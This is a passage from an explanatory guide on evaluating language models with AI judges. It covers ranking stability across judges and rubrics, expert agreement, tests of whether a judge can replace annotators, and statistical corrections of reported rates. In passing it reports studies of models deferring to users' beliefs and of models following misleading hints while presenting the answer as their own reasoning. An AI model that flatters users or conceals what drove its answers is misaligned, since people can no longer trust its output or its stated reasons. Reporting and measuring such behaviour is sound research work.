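Here $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of .89 means 2 pairs are ordered differently, .67 means 6 and .17 means 15.

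Tau counts a swap between near-equal systems the same as any other swap, so evaluators should compare the swaps they see with those produced by rerunning the same judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that between a fifth and three-quarters of each judge's leaderboard fell within the noise of that judge's own reruns. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to users' beliefs, allows for this by reporting that changing the judge preserved every ordering "up to statistically tied models".

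Variance shares show where the differences between cells come from. In the invented table, the rubric accounts for 80.4% of the variation, the judge for 15.2%, the system for 2.8%, and changes in A's lead from cell to cell for 1.5%. That last share includes the reversal, and it should be compared with the system's 2.8% because only changes in the lead can reverse the order.

### Trends that held under other judges

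*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six models still reason in writing after the user switches off their thinking mode. GPT-5.5 judged the text that preceded each answer. It counted a deduction, calculation, comparison or similar step as explicit inference, but not a restatement or a bare assertion. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged all the same texts under the same rubric, and five people labelled a sample.

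| Instruction and question type | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | People (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, yes/no | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Thinking off, multiple choice | 45.6% | 40.7% | 30.4% |
| Thinking off, open-ended | 99.7% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Also told not to reason, yes/no | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Also told not to reason, multiple choice | 5.4% | 5.1% | 11.8% |
| Also told not to reason, open-ended | 62.0% | 61.0% | 57.1% |

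In every column, written inference becomes more common as the possible answers become less restricted, and the explicit instruction reduces it. The human rates differ from the others partly because they come from a sample. On the same sample, GPT-5.5's rates for multiple choice were 29.6% and 11.8%, almost identical to the human rates.

The people agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of the 600 sampled outputs. Of these, 198 had no text before the answer, so agreement was automatic, but agreement on the other 402 was still about 98%. This is strong evidence that the trends don't depend on GPT-5.5. It is weaker evidence that they don't depend on the definition, because both judges and all five people used the same one.

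The direction of political framing effects also held across judges, while the rate of stance reversal varied more. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested whether the wording or premise of a question moves a model's stance. All 60 effects, across ten models, two kinds of framing and three judges, were positive and statistically significant. In one comparison, the rate at which stances reversed was 20.5% under Llama 4 Scout but about 8% under each of the other two judges.

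### Five judges, then seven

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested whether a written profile of how a person reasons helps a model predict what that person will do. The subjects were 14 historical figures who had written autobiographies. Half of each autobiography supplied the profile and facts, and the other half supplied the events to predict. Five judges from Anthropic and OpenAI scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against the relevant passage. A model given the profile and the facts scored 0.89 points higher on average than one given neither.

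The five judges ranked the predictions similarly, with pairwise correlations of .86 to .93, but agreed less on the actual marks (Krippendorff's alpha was .659). Adding two Gemini judges, which marked about a point higher, lowered alpha to .535. It did not change the direction of any main finding or of the effect for any person, though the gain from the profile alone rose from 0.35 to 0.45 points.

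Adding two judges to the original five is a weaker test than it sounds, because an effect can keep its sign even if both new judges disagree with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also covered only 3 of the 13 people in this check. Separate results for each judge would have been more informative.

Gulaya also audited how the judges used the scale. Six of the seven gave full marks when the prediction was the correct passage itself, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15. Adding generic padding to the passage lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average to 1.20. This was one reason for leaving the Gemini judges out of the main panel. The padding test alone doesn't justify that choice, because GPT-4o stayed in despite averaging 3.35, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 3.80.

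A further audit found that the rubric's lowest mark covers both refusals and badly wrong predictions, and that judges gave 9.4% of 192 refusals an average of at least 2. Among answers written without information about the person, longer ones scored higher, with a correlation of .60. Gulaya argues that both patterns inflate scores in the no-information condition, so the true gain is probably larger than 0.89. The length pattern only weakly supports this, because accurate judges would also produce it if refusals were short and deserved low marks. Every judge used the same rubric, so changing judges could not have revealed the ambiguity in its lowest mark, and no human scored the predictions.

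### Rankings that changed

Changing the judge or rubric usually affects the ranking of models less than the reported rates. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests using 12 versions of the judge prompt. The wording changed the reported rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 points. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was .89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate users' needs, three judges agreed only moderately on individual labels (kappas of .35 to .46). Their rankings correlated at .64 to .89, with more changes in the middle ranks than at the top.

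Han and Kim (2026) found a much larger change in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and had five judges decide each one with the answers in both orders. The comparisons covered 33 pairings of nine systems. The last two columns below refer to the 23 pairings in which the human votes clearly favoured one system.

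| Judge | Tau with human ranking | Clear preferences | Matching the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | .17 | 14 | 7 |

Before the experiment, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above .8, but it was .67. Luna's ranking was very different from the voters'. The voters put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places, while Luna favoured Anthropic's answers far more than they did, which probably explains much of the difference. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so another setting might have matched the voters more closely.

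Collecting more verdicts from Luna wouldn't have solved the problem, because even with up to 100 verdicts per pairing, it failed to settle on the voters' preference in 16 of the 23 pairings. Requiring Luna and Haiku to reach the same clear preference helped more. This left 8 conclusions, 7 of them right, but no conclusion for the other 15 pairings. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one they both got wrong. Someone without the human votes would see agreement in both cases and couldn't tell which judges to trust.

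The votes record which answers visitors liked, not which were correct, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons.

Changing the judge's instructions can also change which system leads. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. The instructions used one of two sets of criteria, either included or omitted a task description, and asked the judge either to reason before its verdict or to give only a label. On a scale where 50 is a tie, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.0 to 53.9 in the four setups with reasoning and 49.4 to 49.9 in the four with only a label.

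The scores support the conclusion that GPT-4.1 mini's small lead depends on the output format, but they are too close to 50 to establish that o3-mini was better. Under the original criteria, the label-only instructions also removed a request to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Yorke repeated every setup, which showed how much results vary between runs of the same setup. Rerunning the default setup moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

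### When two rubrics measure different things

Sometimes a result changes because the rubrics measure different things. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had changed its answer to match a misleading hint. A model counted as "faithful" if its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A keyword search put the rate at 74.4%, and sending the cases it missed to three judges raised the rate to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

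A model can mention that a professor suggested B, then present B as the result of its own calculation, which acknowledges the hint without admitting reliance on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the keyword-and-judges method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The average of Qwen's two rates, 83.6%, measures neither how often it mentions hints nor how often it admits relying on them.

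Greater strictness explains only some of these differences. If Sonnet were only stricter, it would accept almost nothing that the other method rejected. That was true for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where only 2 of its 1,097 acceptances had failed the other method, but not for hints hidden in metadata, where 297 of 1,070 had. The methods also used different judges, and there are no human labels to check which was right. Under all three methods, though, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was in the top two and Seed-1.6-Flash was last.

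In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier version's headline claim, that errors spread when every AI agent can read the others' messages, over a similar distinction. In the experiments, three agents planned something together, such as a travel itinerary, and some had false information. In a later set of runs, sharing messages raised the proportion of facts that the judge flagged from 28.9% to 55.4%. But the judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was reporting a teammate's error, as in "the booking agent says Lisbon, but we are going to Barcelona".

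Three judges from different companies re-scored 1,832 saved outputs and separated errors an agent asserted from errors it attributed to someone else. The effect of sharing messages splits accordingly:

$$\underbrace{+20.0}_{\text{any mention}} = \underbrace{-2.1}_{\text{asserted}} + \underbrace{22.0}_{\text{attributed}}$$

The figures are rounded percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from agents reporting one another's mistakes. Averaging the "mention" and "assertion" results would give about +9 points and suggest that errors spread moderately, a conclusion that neither rubric supports.

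Sharing messages could still spread errors slightly. In new trials, it lowered asserted errors by 5.1 points when an error counted only if both judges found it, but raised them by 1.6 points when either judge's finding was enough. No human has checked the labels yet.

### What agreement can miss

If all the judges share a bias, a conclusion can hold across every judge and rubric and still be wrong. All five of Han and Kim's judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the human voters did. Without the human votes, those low ratings would have looked like a robust finding about the systems. Because judges' errors are often correlated, adding more judges may not help. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that two judges were enough to reach its human reference level on task quality, but that no achievable number was enough on two subjective criteria.

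A result can also stay the same across rubrics because the judge ignores them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations while keeping the answers fixed. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. A small, older model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may be wrong. Even so, an evaluator should check that a rubric with a clearly different meaning changes the verdicts before relying on stability across rubrics, such as the two similar ones in *QEDBENCH*.

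Choosing a rubric after seeing the results also raises the chance of reporting a false difference. Suppose two systems are equally good and an evaluator tries six rubrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a false difference. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 26%. Rubrics applied to the same answers give related results, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. Rodrigues tested 12 combinations of Claude judge and prompt, and one showed a statistically significant increase in asserted errors. Reporting only that one would have made part of the withdrawn claim seem supported.

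Yorke therefore recommends choosing a few plausible alternatives in advance and reporting all of them. Rodrigues went further and fixed in advance what the paper would claim under each possible outcome. The idea for the new rubric had come from reading earlier outputs. This is a legitimate way to discover a flaw, but it makes fresh outputs a better test than the old ones.

Some rubrics have to be written from the outputs, because nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will appear. For *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) read six models' responses to 20 prompts in each category, wrote the labels, then applied them unchanged to 100 prompts. One label describes a model that gives its answer but declines to share its reasoning. GPT-5 received it on 99 of 100 prompts that pushed for the reasoning, and the other five models never received it. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the rate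 is high partly because the label was written from GPT-5's own responses. As a safeguard, Jalal-Kamali reran the analysis on only the 80 prompts not used to write the labels.

In a crossed design, each added judge or rubric multiplies the number of verdicts needed. Two systems with 1,000 answers each, three judges and two rubrics require 12,000 verdicts, and running everything twice requires 24,000. This can still be affordable, since Han and Kim spent about $157 on 60,000 judgements. If outputs are long or judges are expensive, an evaluator may have to use a subset of the answers for the additional combinations of judge and rubric. With 200 answers per system and rates near 50%, each gap between the systems has a margin of error of about 10 points. A subset of that size can reveal a collapse like Luna's, but it can't confirm or rule out the reversal of a 6-point lead.

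## Checking and correcting a judge with expert labels

An evaluator needs expert labels to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity. The labels are of little use for this when experts disagree so much that no single label can be treated as correct, or when they give nearly every item the same label.

### How far experts agree

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners each give the same 15 exam essays a mark out of 10. One question concerned a company whose dismissed directors had ordered 20 refrigerators in its name. A candidate correctly concluded that the supplier could demand payment, but didn't cite the section of the law that protects suppliers acting in good faith. The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8.

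The 7 came from the examiner who had marked this question for all 50 candidates, so a dataset with one mark per answer would record a 7. The 1 and the 8 came from the other two examiners, who marked the answer again for the study without seeing the 7. The official rules allow 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover a missing citation. The strictest examiner treated the omission as decisive, while the other two gave credit for the rest of the reasoning.

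A single label for this answer depends mostly on which examiner marked it. Three leading language models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Those marks look far too lenient compared with the strictest examiner's and somewhat severe compared with the other two's. Averaging the examiners' marks gives 5.3, which makes the models look almost perfectly accurate, even though no examiner thought the answer deserved a middling mark. Adding more examiners wouldn't solve this, because someone with authority over the rules has to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing citation.

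Three such answers caused most of the disagreement among the examiners. Krippendorff's alpha was .36 on all 15 answers and .73 without those three. None of the 26 judges in the study consistently agreed with the strict examiner on those three answers. An evaluator who picks the judge that agrees best with the majority will therefore exclude one defensible reading of the rules without noticing.

Legal marking varies widely elsewhere too. *BenGER* cites a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams in Germany. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

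In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, then recorded whether its reasoning included each of four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time across 240 such checks, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only .14.

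The published averages imply that 13 of the students' 720 labels were "no", spread over 11 checks, and that the three students never all agreed that a step was missing. A single student's "yes" is therefore fairly safe to rely on, but a "no" usually came from one student who disagreed with the other two. With so few negatives, the labels can't measure a judge's specificity, and a judge that always answered "yes" would match the majority on 238 of the 240 checks.

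The students also rated how thorough each step was, and the three AI judges' ratings correlated only .16 to .33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. That may be right, but the students' ratings agreed so little beyond chance (alpha was .09) that even an ideal judge would probably correlate only about .5 with their average.

### Whether a judge can replace an expert

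Individual experts don't always match the majority label, so it is hard to say how often a judge should. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each expert in turn. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 examples. The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one person. For each example, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. (For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.)
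2. Calculate $\rho_f$, the share of examples on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and $\rho_h$, the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance in the judge's favour. The judge wins if the result is statistically significant.
4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests.
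5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people the judge beat. The judge passes if it is at least 0.5.

The tolerance accounts for how much cheaper a judge is than a person, so it gives the judge more leeway against more expensive annotators. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose that on 100 answers the judge does at least as well as an expert on 85, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 88. They tie on 73, and the expert is ahead by 3 points. The judge wins this comparison with a tolerance of 0.2 but not with a tolerance of 0.1, because 100 answers are too few to rule out that the expert's true lead is 10 points.

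Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompt. With basic prompts, none of the six beat any of the experts on a set of MT-Bench comparisons, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time. A failure like this can mean the judge is worse than the experts or there were too few examples to tell.

A pass shows that the judge matches the group about as closely as one of its members does, but the group may still be wrong. The test is also too easy when most of the labels are the same. In the Court study, a judge that always answered "yes" would have done at least as well as every student on all 240 checks, and would have passed. The paper on the test includes a modified version for such labels.

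*BenGER* used the test with five reviewers, who marked solutions to German law cases without knowing who or what had written them. Two of the six judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed on human-written solutions, each with a winning rate of .60. On solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate fell to zero, and the other judges' rates also fell.

Both results are uncertain because each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 of the solutions in the test. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's .60 runs from .15 to .95. The 15 model-written solutions provided about nine marks per reviewer, so the zero could partly reflect a lack of data. But the judge's correlation with the reviewers also fell, from .76 on human-written solutions to .64 on model-written ones. The model-written solutions matter most because the benchmark ranks language models.

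The original test requires the same people to label every example, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and checks how much agreement falls. By default, the judge passes if it is clear that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of .70, their disagreement is .30. Disagreement after the replacement must then stay below .33, so alpha has to stay reliably above .67.

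Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which would exclude the students' labels in the Court study.

### Correcting a reported rate

A judge that passes either test can still report the wrong rate. If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the earlier formula for the reported rate can be solved for the true one. With $r$ for the reported rate, $\theta$ for the true rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, that formula becomes

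$$r = \theta\,(s+c-1) + (1-c)$$

Subtracting $1-c$ and dividing by $s+c-1$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues applied it to language-model judges, as did *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

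In the earlier example of a chatbot that admits uncertainty, the judge reported 39.0% for model A under the loose rubric and 18.7% under the strict one. The two corrections are

$$\frac{0.390+0.85-1}{0.95+0.85-1} = \frac{0.240}{0.80} = 0.30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.187+0.99-1}{0.60+0.99-1} = \frac{0.177}{0.59} = 0.30$$

After correction, both rubrics give the true rate of 30% because both sets of error rates are based on the same expert definition of admitting uncertainty. If the experts had used a different definition for each rubric, the corrected rates would differ, as they should.

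The formula can also give an impossible rate. If the judge reported 12% under the loose rubric, the corrected rate would be about −4%, because false alarms alone should have produced nearly 15%. A clearly negative result suggests that the error rates don't apply to these answers.

### What a small labelled sample can support

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

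$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-\theta)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \dfrac{\theta^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled negatives and positives. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the first term. The denominator makes everything worse when the judge is poor. If $s+c-1$ is 0.5, the margin of error doubles, and if it is 0.1, the margin grows tenfold.

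Suppose the judge scores 1,000 of model A's answers, and experts label another 200 chosen at random and find that 60 admit uncertainty. The corrected estimate of 30% then has a margin of error of 6.7 points under the loose rubric and 7.8 under the strict one. The expert labels alone give the same estimate with a margin of 6.4 points, so adding the judge's verdicts makes the result slightly less precise.

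Lee and colleagues found the same thing with real data. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat a plain count of the human labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test set.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction when using a judge to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of 94 labelled dissimilar. The team simulated thousands of alternative samples of papers and error rates to obtain its intervals.

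Even with a good judge, the corrected estimate is fragile when positives are rare. If the rate measured with this judge were 5%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. If the judge had made one more mistake on the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected rate would be 0.9%. The team also had to assume that the error rates held for pairs of human reviewers, because the labelled set contained no such pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

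Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a random labelled sample. It starts from the experts' own count and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{expert rate on labelled answers} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the rest} - \text{judge's rate on labelled answers})$$

Suppose the experts find the behaviour in 33% of the 200 labelled answers. The judge, under the loose rubric, reports 41% on those answers but 39% on the other 1,000. The labelled sample probably contained slightly too many positives by chance, so the estimate should be lower than 33%. With $\lambda$ at 0.59, the estimate is 33 + 0.59 × (39 − 41) = 31.8%.

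A version called PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the true labels, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the experts' count alone. Here are approximate margins of error for the example with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers.

| Method | Loose rubric (points) | Strict rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 6.4 | 6.4 |
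| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| PPI++ | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Getting down to 4.6 points with expert labels alone would take about 380 labels, so the judge has saved the experts 180.

This gain depends on the labelled answers having the same mix as the rest. If half of the labelled answers admitted uncertainty, the experts' rate would be 50% and the judge's rate on them 55%. The simplest version, with $\lambda$ at 1, would estimate 50 + (39 − 55) = 34%. The correction with sensitivity and specificity would still return 30% because it doesn't use the proportion of positives in the labelled set, as Lee and colleagues emphasise. This correction suits an older or deliberately balanced set of labels, provided the judge errs at the same rates on the new answers.

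### When error rates differ between models

Reusing one set of error rates for several models saves labels but can leave the models in the wrong order. In the earlier example where model A expresses doubt indirectly, the judge's sensitivity on model A's answers is 0.35 under the strict rubric, and the measured rates are 11.2% for model A and 12.8% for model B. Correcting both with the usual sensitivity of 0.60 gives 17.3% and 20.0%. Model A's true rate is 30%, so the order is still wrong, and the false gap has grown. Correcting model A's rate with the judge's error rates on model A's answers gives (0.112 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.35 + 0.99 − 1) = 30%.

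Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether they were right. The denominator of the correction, $s+c-1$, was .382 for Qwen's answers but .094 for Gemma's, so the judge did barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen.

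| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval missed the true value.

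Fiedler recommends checking whether $s+c-1$ differs between the models before sharing labels. A clear difference rules out sharing, but sharing can still fail when the check finds none. On maths questions, the difference in $s+c-1$ was small enough to be due to chance, and Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included its true 0.3-point lead.

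Experts therefore need to label some answers from each model in a comparison. A new version of the judge also needs to be checked, but it can score the answers experts have already labelled. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to reveal a large shift in severity.

### Choosing and labelling the answers

The simplest way to estimate a judge's error rates on each model is to have experts label a random sample of that model's answers. This is inefficient for rare behaviours, because if a behaviour occurs in 2% of answers, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four examples. Evaluators can instead label more of the answers that the judge flagged, but they then have to weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

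Under the strict rubric, the judge flags 187 of model A's 1,000 answers and leaves 813 unflagged. If experts label 100 answers from each group, they will find about 96 positives among the flagged answers and 15 among the unflagged ones. Calculating the judge's sensitivity directly from these counts gives 96 out of 111, or nearly 87%, when it is really 60%. Each labelled answer represents 1.87 answers in the flagged group or 8.13 in the unflagged group, and weighting by these numbers corrects the estimate to about 60%.

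Borderline answers, on which judges or rubrics disagree, are the best place to find unclear wording in a rubric, but a judge's error rate will be higher on them than overall. It is sensible to label a batch of them separately, use it to improve the rubric, and leave it out of the error rates unless the evaluator knows how likely each answer was to be selected.

Experts should label answers without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which model wrote each answer, because the verdict or the model's reputation may influence their labels. The Thai examiners didn't know that eight of the 50 candidates were language models. *BenGER* also collected a review of each solution from the person who wrote the task, but left these reviews out of its agreement figures because the task writers knew the intended solution. At least two experts should label part of the sample independently, since otherwise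 nobody can tell whether the judge disagrees with an expert more than experts disagree with each other.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), Forum AI, a company that builds judges from expert opinions, describes one way to settle disagreements between experts. A senior expert decides each disputed item, and the team rewrites any standard that keeps causing disputes. If reasonable experts still differ, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Once labelling is complete, the team stops editing the standards and changes only the judge. If it could still edit the standards, it might bend them towards whatever the judge already does.

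A majority vote gives each item a single label but discards the disagreement among experts, which was the main finding in the Thai study. An evaluator can keep each expert's label alongside the final one and report the judge's results with and without the disputed items.

Evaluators should set aside part of the labelled set until the rubric and the judge are final. Suppose five judges each agree with experts 80% of the time, and an evaluator tests them on 100 answers. If their results are independent, the best of the five will score nearly 85% on average, by luck. On a new set of answers, that judge would be expected to score 80%. Goldfarb and colleagues tested their judge of political neutrality on such a held-out set. Agreement among the experts, measured by alpha, was .72. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of positives it found with the share of its positive labels that were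 right, was .86. Alpha and F1 use different scales, so the higher F1 doesn't mean that the judge was more consistent than the experts.

The RAND paper *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up a judge on four sets of expert-graded tasks, covering essays, biology and attempts to make chatbots produce harmful replies. A single rubric in a single prompt worked best. Its average distance from the expert marks, as a percentage of the scale, was 9 to 25 percentage points smaller than that of baseline judges, which included the small GPT-4.1 Nano.

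RAND's best judge also did as well as human graders, and sometimes better, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But the human graders were nonexperts in a small pilot, so the result supports using a judge in place of nonexpert graders on similar tasks but doesn't show that it can replace a biologist. Dev and colleagues advise developers to check their judges against domain experts before using them.

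In the same study, breaking the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria consistently made the marks less accurate. Pan and colleagues had found that judges did better with one criterion per request, but their judges gave separate pass-or-fail verdicts, while RAND's had to give an overall mark. An evaluator has reason to test both formats on the labelled set.

### What to report

Readers should be able to see how a published rate was calculated and how far to trust it. Fiedler proposes a checklist that includes the type of correction, the source of the labels, the judge's error rates, and what the confidence intervals cover. A report on the chatbot example that combines this checklist with the choices described earlier could contain the following.

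| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, dates of the runs, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Rubric | Full text of both rubrics and the prompt, with one answer per request |
| Doubtful cases | "No" if the judge is unsure; one rerun for an unreadable reply, then "no"; number of each |
| Expert labels | 200 random answers per model, two blind experts each, their agreement before discussion |
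| Error rates for model A | Loose: sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.85. Strict: 0.60 and 0.99. Intervals for all four |
| Error rates for model B | The same four figures from model B's own answers |
| Reported rates, loose rubric | Model A 39.0%, model B 31.0% |
| Reported rates, strict rubric | Model A 18.7%, model B 12.8% |
| Corrected rates | Model A 30%, model B 20%, with the method and margins of error |

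A report should include the raw rates alongside any corrected ones, because another team may later have better estimates of the judge's error rates and want to redo the correction. It should also give the number of labels behind each error rate. A specificity of 0.99 could come from 139 correct verdicts out of 140 or from 1,386 out of 1,400, and the smaller sample leaves much more uncertainty about the false alarm rate.

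If the judge can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones for one model, as with Gemma's biology answers, trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable result would be misleading. The evaluator should say that this judge can't settle the comparison, and either use a better judge or report the experts' labels alone.
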